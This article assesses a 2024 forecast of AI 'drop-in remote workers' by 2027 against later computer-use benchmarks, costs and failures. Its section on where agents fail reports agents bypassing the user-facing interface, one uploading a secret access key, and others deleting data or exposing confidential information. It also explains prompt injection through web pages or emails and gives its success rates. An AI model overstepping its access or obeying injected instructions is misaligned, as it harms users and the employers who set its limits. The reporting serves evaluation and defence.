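# The forecast of drop-in remote workers by 2027, and how AI agents measure up

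## What the 2024 essay predicted and why it said 2027

A drop-in remote worker is an AI agent that can take over a job done entirely by computer, without the employer having to adapt more than it would for a new human hire. *Situational Awareness* (Aschenbrenner, 2024), a series of essays on the coming decade of AI, forecast that such workers would exist by the end of 2027. An employer could tell whether an AI was doing an office job, so this forecast is easier to check than the many that concern an AI's level of intelligence, which is hard to observe.

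Leopold Aschenbrenner was in his early twenties when he published the 165-page series in June 2024. *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy into profit* (Goldman, 2025) traces his path from a Columbia degree at 19 to the charitable arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and, after FTX collapsed, to OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. He joined its "superalignment" team, which worked on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI fired him in April 2024, officially for leaking internal information, an account he disputes. When he released the series two months later, he also launched a hedge fund that invests based on the same view of the future.

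Aschenbrenner therefore gains if investors come to share his forecast and loses if markets move against it. The fund lost 65% in the third quarter of 2026 but was still up 88.5% for the year through September, according to an investor letter described in *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees 'full-on superintelligence in 2028'* (Dina, 2026). The letter, dated 24 November 2026, puts the arrival of superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond the best human experts, in 2028, so he has evidently not moved to a slower timetable.

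Aschenbrenner writes that his argument is based on public information, his own ideas, general knowledge of the field and San Francisco gossip, so outsiders can retrace most of it without inside data.

### Models, tokens and agents

These systems are large language models, neural networks that learn from enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next. They read and write in tokens, units of text that are on average a little shorter than an English word. A model's context window is the amount of text it can take into account at once. Text outside the window doesn't affect the answer unless a person or program puts it back in.

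Training on text produces a base model, which has learned a great deal but mostly continues whatever text it receives. Developers then train it further, often by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a rule or a human rater scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people provide the scores, turned base models into usable chatbots.

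An agent is a language model run in a loop. It uses a tool, receives the result and chooses its next action, whereas a chatbot stops after answering. An agent fixing a software bug might search the code, edit a file, run the tests, read the error message and edit again. The scaffold is the software around the model that runs this loop and gives the model tools, memory and instructions.

### The forecast as a set of claims

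The drop-in worker appears in the first chapter of the series, *From GPT-4 to AGI*. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, is the starting point of the forecast. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a term with no settled definition; Aschenbrenner means an AI system that could fully do his own job or his friends', including the work of an AI researcher. The chapter has no list of tests, but a reader can draw six claims from it:

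- The agent uses a computer as a person does. It joins video calls, sends messages and emails, reads shared documents and works in the company's own applications.
- It goes through onboarding like a new human hire and comes to know the company and its work.
- It completes big projects alone, of a size that would take a person weeks.
- Employers can put it to work with little effort to rebuild their workflows around it.
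- It can do nearly every job that people could do remotely.
- All of this arrives by the end of 2027.

Aschenbrenner's "weeks" are weeks of human time, since he writes of the model-equivalent of a person going away for weeks. An agent that finished such a project in an afternoon would therefore meet his prediction. The sentence containing "drop-in remote worker" gives no year. Nearby passages give the date as "by 2027", while the chapter's summary has "by the end of 2027". It is fairer to hold him to the later date.

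The claim about the range of jobs is by far the hardest to fulfill. An agent might fit easily into one company's accounts department and be useless in most other jobs. Aschenbrenner moves quickly from something that "looks a lot like" a drop-in worker to systems that could automate basically all cognitive jobs, but the two could easily arrive years apart.

He partly separates what AI will be able to do from how widely it will be used. He allows that robotics may take longer and that regulation or social choices could slow the spread of AI in medicine and law, so a hospital without AI staff in 2028 would not refute him. But in his fourth claim, he expects integration to be so easy that the economic gains could come in a sudden jump.

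Reliability is missing from the list because *From GPT-4 to AGI* contains no figure for it. Aschenbrenner describes an agent that can reason, plan and correct its own errors, and assumes that it succeeds often enough for an employer to let it work unsupervised. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI agents, points out that some tasks are worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more, because failure has serious consequences and the result is hard to check. The essay's description fits both an agent that completes half of its weeks-long projects and one that completes 98% of them, though few employers would value the two equally.

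Aschenbrenner does not attach a probability to the forecast. He calls AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible" and elsewhere writes that the world is on course for it. He lists ways the forecast could fail. Developers could run out of training data, or the long-running trends could break. The improvements that turn a chatbot into an agent might not go far enough, which would leave the world with expert chatbots instead of expert coworkers. He says the error bars are large and that a breakthrough could bring AGI sooner.

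### Counting orders of magnitude

The date comes from an extrapolation. An order of magnitude, or OOM in the essay's shorthand, is a factor of ten: two of them make a hundredfold, and half of one makes about threefold. Aschenbrenner counts orders of magnitude of effective compute, which is the computation that goes into training a model multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. If a new algorithm reaches the same performance with a tenth of the computation, effective compute has risen tenfold, although nobody has bought a single chip. Because orders of magnitude are logarithms, the two factors add:

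OOMs of effective compute = OOMs of physical compute + OOMs of algorithmic efficiency

*From GPT-4 to AGI* has estimates for the four years before GPT-4 and for the four years after it.

| Period | Physical compute | Algorithmic efficiency | Effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-4 (2023) | 3.5 to 4 | 1 to 2 | 4.5 to 6 |
| GPT-4 to the end of 2027 | 2 to 3 | 1 to 3, best guess 2 | 3 to 6, best guess about 5 |

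The figures for past training compute are based on estimates by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. GPT-2 took about 4 × 10²¹ arithmetic operations to train, and GPT-4 took between 8 × 10²⁴ and 4 × 10²⁵. Aschenbrenner thinks a training cluster costing tens of billions of dollars, which would add two more orders of magnitude of compute, is very likely by the end of 2027. He thinks a cluster costing more than $100 billion, which would add three, is plausible.

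His best guess is a little higher than his trendlines imply. He puts both trends at about half an order of magnitude a year, so over four years each adds two orders of magnitude, for a combined 10,000-fold increase. His headline figure is 100,000-fold, and the extra order of magnitude roughly requires the larger cluster, which he calls only plausible. He therefore assumes slightly more growth than the straight-line extrapolation he advertises, though the gap is small compared with the width of his range. Delisle (2025), in *Situational Awareness: A One-Year Retrospective*, compared the estimates with public data through June 2025 and found that they mostly held up, but warned that such work is noisy.

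Aschenbrenner uses an analogy to translate effective compute into ability. He likens GPT-2, which could string together a few plausible sentences, to a preschooler, and GPT-4, which beat most high-school students on standard exams, to a smart high-schooler. By this reasoning, another jump of similar size should produce something like a PhD or an expert in the field. He admits that comparing AI with human intelligence is difficult and flawed, but uses the comparison as a rough guide.

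The hundred-thousandfold increase matters less for the remote-worker forecast than for the rest of the essay. Aschenbrenner writes that the drop-in worker will probably need somewhat better base models than GPT-4, but "possibly not even that much better". If so, the forecast doesn't need most of that increase. It depends mainly on the other half of the argument, which he calls the hardest to quantify.

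### Unhobbling and its three ingredients

Aschenbrenner uses "unhobbling" to mean changes, such as adding tools or allowing longer reasoning, that release ability a model already has, as opposed to training a bigger model. His first example is solving hard maths problems. A person who had to answer with the first thing that came to mind would usually fail, and language models worked this way until the early 2020s. Prompting them to write out intermediate steps, called chain of thought, improved their results on maths and reasoning at least as much as a tenfold increase in effective compute.

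*From GPT-4 to AGI* gives further examples. Human raters liked a small model with reinforcement learning from human feedback as much as a model over 100 times larger without it. GPT-4 solved about 2% of the problems in SWE-bench, a test made from real software repairs, but 14% to 23% inside the scaffold of Devin, an early coding agent. On METR's agent tasks, the GPT-4 base model scored 5%, the version OpenAI released scored 20%, and a version with better training, tools and scaffold scored nearly 40%. The METR results are the clearest evidence that much of the model's ability was unused, because the base model stayed the same throughout.

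For the step from chatbot to coworker, Aschenbrenner thinks three ingredients are missing: onboarding, more thinking time and the use of a computer.

He compares GPT-4 to a smart new hire five minutes after arrival. The model has not read the company's documents or old chat messages, talked to the team or learned the code. A new hire needs about a month to pick these things up and become quite useful. He suggests giving the model a very long context window, so that an employer could load all this material into it. Windows had grown from about 2,000 tokens with GPT-3 to 32,000 with GPT-4 and more than a million with Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. When Google put a dictionary and grammar materials for Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers, into Gemini's window, the model learned to translate into Kalamang about as well as a person with the same materials.

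Putting information in a model's context window is not the same as teaching it a job. Aschenbrenner grants in a footnote that people turn what they have just read into lasting skill through practice, and that nobody had an equivalent way to move what a model picks up in its window into the model itself, an ability usually called continual learning. The new-hire comparison also still applies. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that its measure of the longest tasks agents can do is closer to what a new hire or an outside contractor could manage than to a day's work by a professional who knows the job.

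Using a computer seemed to him the most straightforward of the three. ChatGPT in 2024 was like a person in a sealed box who could be reached only by text. Models that take in images as well as text could read a screen, and he expected developers to let them operate a whole computer at once, rather than adding tools one at a time.

Thinking time gets the longest treatment and the only numbers.

### Turning tokens into working time

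Test-time compute is the computation a model uses while working on a task, rather than during training. A language model uses it mainly to write tokens, so a longer chain of reasoning takes more test-time compute. Aschenbrenner estimates that GPT-4 could use a few hundred tokens of reasoning coherently, and he asks what would happen if a model could use millions.

He converts tokens into human time to make the question vivid. He assumes that a person thinks at about 100 tokens a minute, based roughly on inner monologue, and works 40 hours a week. A workweek is then 40 × 60 × 100 = 240,000 tokens. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), a METR paper, counts 167 working hours in a month, which is almost exactly a million tokens at the same rate. The table lists his categories beside the exact token counts.

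| Tokens a model can use well | Human time in the essay | Exact count at 100 tokens a minute | Extra test-time compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hundreds | A few minutes | 300 for three minutes | None: ChatGPT in 2024 |
| Thousands | Half an hour | 3,000 | 1 OOM |
| Tens of thousands | Half a workday | 24,000 | 2 OOMs |
| Hundreds of thousands | A workweek | 240,000 | 3 OOMs |
| Millions | Several months | About 1 million a month | 4 OOMs |

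A three-week project, the kind the forecast requires, comes to 720,000 tokens, between 1,000 and 10,000 times as many as Aschenbrenner thought GPT-4 could use.

Aschenbrenner then estimates how much such a gain would help. In a 2021 study of the board game Hex, Jones found that about 1.2 orders of magnitude more test-time compute could replace one order of magnitude of training compute, so a small program could match a bigger one by searching longer. At that rate, four orders of magnitude more test-time compute would replace 4 ÷ 1.2 ≈ 3.3 orders of magnitude of training compute. Aschenbrenner rounds this to three, roughly the distance from GPT-3 to GPT-4. He qualifies the estimate with "if a similar relationship held". This is a big assumption, because Hex has fixed rules and a clear winner that let a program check whether a longer search has found something better, and office work seldom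 offers such a signal.

The table also assumes that models can keep a long chain of thought on course. In 2024 they could read long texts but not write them, because after a while they strayed from the task or got stuck. Aschenbrenner guessed that a small amount of reinforcement learning might fix this by teaching them to notice mistakes, make plans and search among possible solutions.

His prediction about the method soon came true. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained through reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering, and its accuracy rose as it spent more time reasoning. Other developers released similar models within months, including the Chinese company DeepSeek in January 2025.

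### Does the conversion hold?

The claim that longer thinking helps is separate from the claim that 240,000 tokens amount to a week of work. Token counts from working agents allow at least a rough check on the second claim.

*On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files* (2026) reports the time and tokens coding agents used on software tasks with and without an AGENTS.md file, a page of standing instructions that a project keeps for such agents. Without the file, the average run lasted 163 seconds, during which the agent wrote 5,745 tokens and read 353,010. At 100 tokens a minute, the tokens written correspond to 57 minutes of human work and the tokens read to 59 hours, or about one and a half working weeks. The estimate of human work therefore depends heavily on which tokens are put into the formula.

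The gap arises because the scaffold typically sends the model the whole record of the task so far at every step. If each of n steps adds k tokens to the record, the model reads k × n(n + 1)/2 tokens in all. Twenty steps of 1,000 tokens produce a record of 20,000 tokens, but the model reads 210,000, nearly all of them repeats. In the AGENTS.md study, about 93% of the tokens read were cached, meaning the system had already processed the same text and could reuse the result. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) shows a similar pattern for eight leading models on SWE-bench Verified, a checked subset of the software-repair test. Agents used far more tokens than a chat about code or a single-answer coding problem, and most of the extra tokens were ones they read.

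Counting only the tokens written is more favorable to the essay and closer to what Aschenbrenner meant, because he was writing about producing thought rather than consuming it. That count gives 57 minutes, a believable time for a modest change to a program. This is only a loose check because the study timed agents, not people.

Even on the more generous reading, token counts are a poor measure of working time. Runs averaged 5,745 written tokens, but the median was only 2,925, because a minority of very long runs pulled the average up. With the AGENTS.md file, the average fell by a fifth, to 4,591, mainly because there were fewer of those very long runs. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) likewise found tasks on which a more careful specification cuts token use substantially. A person with good instructions also works faster, so this does not invalidate the comparison, but an agent that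 uses 240,000 tokens may have done a week's thinking or may have used most of them on a wrong idea.

The agents in the AGENTS.md study wrote about 2,100 tokens a minute. At that pace, they would produce the essay's workweek of tokens in less than two hours. This speed also suggests that agents need more than tokens to do a week of human work.

There is some evidence that later tokens move the work forward less and less. The Decoder describes a METR measure called the expenditure horizon, which compares how much an AI agent and a human each have to spend to achieve the same improvement on a task. The agent is cheaper up to a certain budget, after which the human is cheaper. If the essay's table held at every scale, an hour of human work would always equal the same number of tokens, and at fixed prices the agent would be cheaper at every budget or at none. The change in which is cheaper means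 that beyond some point another hour of human work adds more than the tokens the same money would buy.

The conversion is tolerable as an illustration for short tasks, but it breaks down as tasks approach the length of the weeks-long projects it was meant to make plausible. Measuring how long a task agents can complete requires testing them on tasks that people have been timed doing, rather than counting tokens.

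### The objections of 2024

Some early critics questioned what the essay's orders of magnitude were measuring. Training compute is measured in arithmetic operations, and algorithmic efficiency can be defined in terms of them. Unhobbling has no unit of its own, yet Aschenbrenner proposes to track it on the same scale. The critics found the figure of 100 tokens a minute equally doubtful, since human thought is more than an inner monologue. They also objected that the word "hobbled" could excuse any failure. If GPT-4 has the raw intelligence of a smart high-schooler but fails at something any high-schooler can do, one can blame the failure on hobbling, so no failure ever counts against the comparison.

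The best reply to the charge that the numbers are made up is that the gains from unhobbling can be measured indirectly, by finding how much more training compute an unimproved model would need to reach the same score. Epoch AI surveyed techniques such as scaffolds and tool use this way and found them typically worth a 5-fold to 30-fold increase in training compute. *From GPT-4 to AGI* also does not count unhobbling in the 3 to 6 orders of magnitude, and Aschenbrenner concedes there that a common scale is hard to construct.

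The indirect method does not support the part of the forecast about remote workers, because it needs a model that can already do the task a little. A model that cannot open a spreadsheet scores zero at any size, so there is no ratio to calculate. In 2024, operating a computer and learning how a company works were abilities of this kind. Aschenbrenner had a plausible list of things to fix for them, but no trendline from which to derive the year 2027.

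Kannegieter (2024) made a broader case in *AI Timelines and National Security*, published in Lawfare, which covers law and national security. Kannegieter claimed that several obstacles would take new methods and more than three years to overcome, but did not consider any obstacle permanent.

One objection concerned reasoning. Kannegieter argued that language models match patterns in their training data and fail on problems unlike anything they have seen. The evidence included ARC, a series of abstract visual puzzles on which the best model had scored 43% by July 2024, against a human average of 84%. Later results weakened this objection. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3, a successor to o1, scored 87.5% on a set of these puzzles using a very large amount of computation.

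Kannegieter's objection to unhobbling itself is stronger. Access to the internet does not make a model better at deciding what to look up or which result to trust, and writing out steps helps only if they are the right steps. Reinforcement learning could train those choices too by rewarding successful attempts, but only if someone can tell which attempts succeeded. Kannegieter noted that Aschenbrenner's own example of such training, the Go program AlphaGo, had a clear win or loss at the end of every game, and that most tasks have no such clear result. METR similarly notes about its own tests that most jobs involve other people and results that no program can score, and that agents did worse on the messier tasks.

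The argument about data is similar. Kannegieter cited an estimate that high-quality public text could run out around 2028, and added that much expertise has never been written down. Aschenbrenner had anticipated the first problem and expected developers to get round it with artificial data and models that learn from their own attempts. The success of reasoning models supports him where answers are easy to check, as in maths and code. He had less of an answer to the second problem. In a footnote, he observes that the internet holds hardly any complete records of a person's reasoning over a month-long project, and that models would need a new kind of training to learn to reason that way.

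Kannegieter's last concern was hallucinations, the false but convincing statements that language models produce. He worried that they would accumulate, so that a research agent that occasionally invents a fact and builds on it would soon have worthless results. An agent that tests its work as it goes can catch some of these errors, and Aschenbrenner hoped reinforcement learning would teach this sort of self-correction. He did not estimate how many errors it would catch. By Kannegieter's count, the word "hallucination" appears once in the essay's 165 pages.

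## Operating a computer as a person does

Aschenbrenner thought computer use would be the most straightforward of his three missing ingredients, and for short tasks he was right. In spring 2024, the best agent finished about one in eight of the small desktop tasks in a standard test. By June 2026, the best agents finished more than four in five, well above the human score. Success is much less certain in longer office work, where an agent can complete most of an expense claim but still submit the wrong amount.

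### From screenshot to click

An agent that operates a screen starts with a goal in plain language, such as booking a room for Thursday. The scaffold takes a screenshot and passes it to the model, which interprets it and writes an action, such as a click at certain coordinates, a scroll or some typed text. The scaffold carries out the action, waits a few seconds and takes another screenshot. If the new screenshot shows that the calendar has opened on the wrong week, the model can click the arrow to go back. The loop ends when the agent marks the job as finished, the software crashes or the agent reaches its step limit.

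Some agents also receive an accessibility tree, the structured list of buttons, fields and labels that a computer keeps for screen-reading software (*Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents*, 2026). The model can then find a button by name instead of by appearance, though many programs label their buttons badly.

Clicking the right spot on a screen is no longer the main difficulty for AI agents. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026, reports a score of 92.7% on ScreenSpot-Pro, a test of whether a model can locate items on the screens of professional software. The model's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 76.9%.

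Timing is harder because the agent sees nothing between screenshots. *OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) describes a travel-booking task in which an advertisement drifts across the page. A person would close it without thinking. The agent correctly locates the close button, but the button has moved by the time the agent clicks.

### When code works better

An agent can also do office work without looking at the screen. It can write a short program, type commands into a terminal or use an application programming interface (API), a set of commands through which one program controls another. But someone has to connect the agent to each application's API separately. *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (Franzen, 2026) presents screen operation as OpenAI's way to avoid that work.

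Writing code suits jobs with a lot of data in a regular form, such as adding up 500 invoices or moving customer records between systems, because a program can repeat the same steps for every item. Working through the screen suits old web portals that have no API, slides whose layout matters, and checks of how a website looks to a visitor. Many jobs need both. For example, an agent might read a receipt on the screen, do the sums in code and fill in a form by clicking.

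Models differ in how they divide their work between code and the screen. XLANG Lab found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 devoted 78% of its effort to code, files and APIs, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 divided its effort about equally between code and the screen. Both approaches caused errors in a purchase-order task. GPT-5.5 edited the spreadsheet's underlying file and overwrote a protected row. Opus 4.7 kept the spreadsheet intact but missed an approval recorded in another application. Models that kept switching between code and the screen failed outright more often, but XLANG Lab ran each model only once and does not claim that the switching caused the failures.

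### What the desktop tests measure

OSWorld, released in April 2024, has 369 tasks in ordinary desktop software. Each task starts from a saved state of a virtual machine, a simulated computer that testers can reset exactly. At the end, a script checks the machine to see whether the file, setting or message is correct.

Computer science students completed 72.4% of the tasks in OSWorld. They had not used the software before, so the figure reflects the performance of capable newcomers rather than office staff who know their programs. In 2024, the best model at first completed about 12%, and a Claude model that Anthropic released in October to operate a computer scored 14.9% from screenshots alone. OpenAI's Computer-Using Agent scored 38.1% in January 2025. On OSWorld-Verified, a corrected version of the test, GPT-5.4 scored 75.0% in March 2026, and R&D World (2026) lists 85.0% for Anthropic's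 Claude Fable 5 in June.

These tasks take a person about two minutes. OSWorld 2.0, which XLANG Lab released in June 2026, has 108 tasks that take a person a median of about 1.6 hours. In one, the agent files an expense claim. It has to follow the company's guide, find receipts in an inbox, match them to bank charges and take account of an email that arrives while it is working. If the evidence is inconsistent, it should ask the user, a role played by another language model.

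The testers give each agent two scores. A task averages about 27 checkpoints, and the partial score is the average credit for them. The strict score counts only tasks the agent gets entirely right. An agent that passes 26 of 27 equally weighted checkpoints on every task would have a partial score of 96% and a strict score of zero. AI companies mostly advertise the partial score, but an employer who wants to hand over a job needs to know the strict one.

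| Version of the test | Model | Partial score | Strict score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld 2.0, June, all tasks | Claude Opus 4.8 | 54.8% | 20.6% |
| OSWorld 2.0, June, all tasks | GPT-5.5 | 49.5% | 13.0% |
| OSWorld 2.0, August, offline tasks | Claude Opus 5 | 70.2% | |
| OSWorld 2.0, August, offline tasks | GPT-6 Astra | 72.6% | |
| OSWorld 2.0, August | Claude Fable 5.1 | 77.9% | 41.7% |
| OSWorld 2.1, offline tasks | GPT-6 Astra | 79.5% | |
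| OSWorld 2.1, offline tasks | Gemini 4 Carbon | 81.5% | |
| OSWorld 2.1, offline tasks | Claude Opus 5.5 | 87.2% | |
| OSWorld 2.1, offline tasks | Claude Fable 5.2 | 89.3% | |

The version 2.1 scores come from *Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic's product page for the model it released in November. The offline tasks are those that need no internet access. Some of the apparent progress comes from changes to the test, since the same GPT-6 Astra model scored seven points higher on version 2.1 than on version 2.0. Fable 5.2's lead of almost ten points over Astra on the same version is more informative.

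*GPT-6 Astra vs. Claude Fable 5.1* (eWeek, 2026) gives Fable 5.1 a score of 77.9% with partial credit and 41.7% for tasks completed in full. Both figures probably come from Anthropic's own run, which according to OpenAI used modified tasks and grading, but they are still the best indication of how often a recent model finishes a whole task. On the tasks it didn't complete, Fable 5.1 earned (77.9 − 41.7) ÷ (100 − 41.7) ≈ 62% of the available credit, against 43% for Opus 4.8 in June. It also completed about twice as many tasks as Opus 4.8, but more than half of its work still needed someone to find and fix a fault.

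Agents' Last Exam covers a wider range of jobs. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) describes it as a set of more than 1,000 tasks from experts in 55 professional subfields, which agents carry out in real Windows and Linux software. GPT-6 Astra scored 59.3%. GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra and 5.5 points higher than Fable 5.2, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026). Clicking matters less in this benchmark, because graphical software is the main tool in only about a third of the public tasks.

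### Speed and cost

Agents used to be slow at operating a computer, but they are now faster than people on long tasks. OpenAI estimates that GPT-6 Astra needs roughly 40 minutes for an OSWorld 2.0 task, compared with 75 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The median human time is 1.6 hours. That figure covers the full set of tasks, while OpenAI's estimates cover only the offline ones, but the agent's advantage is too large for this difference to explain.

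Cost was an obstacle in June. An attempt at an OSWorld 2.0 task cost about $72 with Opus 4.8 and $25 with GPT-5.5. Dividing these costs by each model's strict score gives about $350 and $196 per completed task, excluding the cost of checking which attempts succeeded. Few employers would pay that much for an hour and a half of clerical work. Opus 4.8 also used six times as many tokens as GPT-5.5 but scored only about five points higher on partial credit.

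Costs have since fallen quickly. Newsroom America reports that GPT-6.2 Astra achieved its higher score on Agents' Last Exam for less than a third of what GPT-6 Astra cost, and for 5% of the cost of Fable 5.2. These are OpenAI's figures, and the Fable 5.2 result excludes nine tasks that used a fallback model. If costs on desktop tasks fell at a similar rate, price would soon matter less to an employer than the time spent checking the agent's work.

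### The essay's own examples

Of the computer tasks that *From GPT-4 to AGI* names, agents have made the most progress in using developer tools. They routinely edit code, run tests and propose changes for a programmer to approve. Most of this work happens through text commands, so agents could start on it earlier than on tasks that need a mouse.

AI agents also routinely read and write shared documents and do research online. Companies sell agents that fill in spreadsheets, draft reports and build slides from a template. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra follows existing templates better than its earlier models.

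Agents' performance with email and chat is more mixed. They can summarise an inbox, draft a reply or update a customer record after a message, but they find it harder to keep up with a conversation while doing something else. In the purchase-order task, a chat message changed the rules while the agent was reading another request, and a later message changed the budget again. Agents tended to carry on with the plan they already had, which would soon cause problems if a human colleague did it.

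Several of the more impressive examples are still demonstrations. OpenAI showed GPT-6 Astra filling in a US tax return, working in the data tool Power BI and making an appointment at a motor-vehicle office. The clips are edited excerpts, and employers can't learn from a successful clip how many attempts fail.

Agents rarely take part in video calls the way a colleague would. Software that joins meetings to record and summarise them has been common for years, but it rarely contributes. A participant has to follow several voices, notice what is on the shared screen and speak at the right moment, and an agent that looks at the screen once every few seconds is badly suited to that. The desktop tests above use files, websites and written messages, so their scores don't indicate how well an agent would do in a meeting.

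### What became of Devin

Aschenbrenner described Devin as an early glimpse of the drop-in worker. The start-up Cognition had announced Devin in March 2024 as the first AI software engineer, but Aschenbrenner said he did not know how well it worked in practice.

Cognition's evidence was modest. The essay gives two SWE-bench figures for Devin, and only the lower one was for work without help. The higher one came from a smaller sample of problems on which Devin also received the tests its solution would have to pass. Few real assignments include such tests. Cognition also released a video of Devin doing a paid job from the freelance site Upwork. The programmer Carl Brown reviewed the video and found that Devin had spent time fixing errors in code it had written and had not delivered what the client asked for.

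Independent users had little success with the first version of Devin on general sale, which cost $500 a month. Three researchers at the AI lab Answer.AI gave it 20 tasks and reported in January 2025 that it had failed at 14 and succeeded at three, with three inconclusive. They could not predict which tasks it would complete, and it sometimes spent days on impossible approaches. The trial was small, but it was similar to how an employer would test a new hire on probation.

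Cognition released a cheaper second version of Devin in April 2025, starting at $20 a month. In its review of that year, the company reported that customers had accepted 67% of the code changes Devin proposed, up from 34% a year earlier. These are Cognition's own figures, and they don't measure how many jobs Devin has taken over.

In September 2026 Cognition put GPT-6 Astra into Devin on the day of the model's release. Silas Alberti, a research executive there, said Astra's computer use had improved Devin's software testing, with clearer reports and easier-to-follow videos. Devin now writes programs and also checks them by using the screen. Much of its progress since 2024 has probably come from better models, not from the scaffold that Aschenbrenner singled out. The top score on Cognition's own FrontierCode 2.0 test is 49.1% in Anthropic's comparison, so even the best models are some way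 from replacing a programmer by that standard.

### Where agents still fail

Agents' clearest weakness is long sequences of steps. In XLANG Lab's tests, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 completed 20% to 24% of the tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes, and none of those that take more than 163 minutes. Under strict scoring, a single mistake is enough to fail a task, and mistakes add up over hundreds of steps. Agents also forgot details they had read early on, and spent less than 7% of their effort on recovering from mistakes. The exact figures are out of date, since newer models now lead and finish more tasks.

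Task length only partly explains the difficulty. Of the tasks that take a person under half an hour, only 11% were easy for the agents and 44% were hard. Some needed quick reactions or a careful look at a finished image.

Agents fail in a different way when the software is unfamiliar. Given an engineering drawing and the design program FreeCAD, they built a support bracket that looked plausible but had the wrong geometry. In a video-editing task, they produced something similar to the target but without the timeline an editor would need to change it. A person new to these programs would also struggle, but would be more likely to notice that the result was wrong.

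Logins and permissions play a smaller part in the tests than they would in an office. XLANG Lab built its own copies of websites partly because live sites block automated visitors. An agent doing real work faces those blocks, along with passwords and codes sent to someone's phone, and an employer has to decide which accounts it may use. Agents have not always stayed within such limits. In about a third of their OSWorld 2.0 runs, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 bypassed the interface a user would see, and in one case an agent uploaded a project that still contained a secret access key.

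Newer models do better on this point. OpenAI tests for mistakes such as exposing confidential information, sharing a dashboard too widely or deleting data, in situations chosen to provoke them. GPT-6 Astra produced unintended results in 2.4% of cases, Fable 5.1 in 9.5% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 22.0%. OpenAI designed the test and ran it on its own product, so there is reason for some caution about the ranking, but the drop between its own two models is large.

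The last problem, prompt injection, is specific to agents. A web page or email can contain text written to take control of any agent that reads it, such as an instruction to forward the user's messages to a stranger. This works because the model receives the user's instructions and the page's contents as the same kind of input, and cannot reliably tell which to obey. When Anthropic tested its browser agent in August 2025, such attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without special defences and 11.2% with them.

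Later results are harder to interpret. eWeek reports that a fallback model supplied about 23% of the answers in one prompt-injection test of Fable 5.1, so the result partly describes a different model. Companies can limit the damage from prompt injection by having a person approve payments, deletions and outgoing messages, but then someone has to stay near the computer while the agent works.

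## Learning a company and a job

An agent that can operate every program in an office still has to learn how that office works, such as which of two price lists is current and which client expects a phone call before an invoice. In *From GPT-4 to AGI*, Aschenbrenner suggested that a very long context window could supply what a new hire learns in the first month. Agents can now work from large collections of company files, but they still miss requirements scattered across them. They have made less progress in getting better at a job by doing it.

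### What familiarity is worth

METR has some data on how much faster people work when they know a project. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, it took five recent issues (problems to fix or changes to make) from one of its internal code repositories and compared how long the repository's maintainers and outside contractors needed to complete them. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long.

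Lack of skill probably doesn't explain the gap, because METR's contractors for such work average about five years of relevant experience. The maintainers already knew where to look in the code. Five issues from one repository are too few for a precise estimate, and the contractors would presumably have sped up after a few weeks, but even the lower ratio is large.

METR also ran three AI models from 2024 on the issues. Their results fitted the pattern from its other tests when METR measured each issue's length by the contractors' time. METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes human newcomers, at which it predicts that an agent will succeed at a given rate. At the ratios above, a task that takes a contractor eight hours would take a maintainer between 27 and 96 minutes, so an agent with an eight-hour time horizon may replace much less than a day of an experienced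 employee's work.

METR makes its test tasks self-contained so that they are fair to both people and agents, but most real work draws on earlier conversations and unwritten knowledge. If an agent could acquire that knowledge, it might benefit from it as much as the maintainers did, which is why Aschenbrenner expected so much from onboarding.

### Loading the files or searching them

The simplest way to onboard an agent is to put the company's documents into its context window. The model then has their exact wording and can connect a remark in an email with a figure in a contract. But the model retains nothing after the session unless the scaffold reloads the material.

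The rapid growth of context windows up to 2024 has not continued. Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released in September 2026, has a window of a million tokens, about the same as Gemini 1.5 Pro had in 2024. That is roughly 1,500 pages, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5.5 (max with fallback)*, a data page from an independent firm that tests AI models. The files of a small project might fit. But Engram's *Learning in a world of notes* (2026), a set of experiments by a company that works on memory for agents, uses a made-up law firm with about 100 million tokens of emails, memos, legal documents and spreadsheets, enough to fill that window a hundred times.

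Price is less of an obstacle than the size of the context window. Opus 5.5 costs $4 per million tokens read, with a 95% discount for text the system has already processed. With a full window, the first step would cost about $4 and each later one about 20 cents, so a hundred steps would cost about $24. Without the discount, they would cost $400.

Search avoids the size limit because the documents stay in their folders and the agent looks up what it needs by keyword, file name or similarity of meaning. This loses no information, but the agent learns only what it searches for, and it won't search for a rule if nothing suggests that the rule exists.

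Old documents also cause trouble. In Engram's example, a new engineer asks which setup instructions to follow. The workspace contains an old guide and a newer one that replaces only part of it, and a search for "setup" could easily return both. A colleague would know which parts were still valid, but an agent has to work it out by comparing dates and contents, and it may stop at the first guide that looks complete.

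### AA-Briefcase: working from a project's files

AA-Briefcase, which Artificial Analysis introduced in June 2026, is the fullest test of whether agents can take in a workplace's material. It has four projects, each covering several weeks of work, in data science, product management, banking operations and strategy for heavy industry. People from companies such as Google and McKinsey spent months developing the 91 tasks, which require agents to produce work such as a financial model, a board presentation or a design mock-up.

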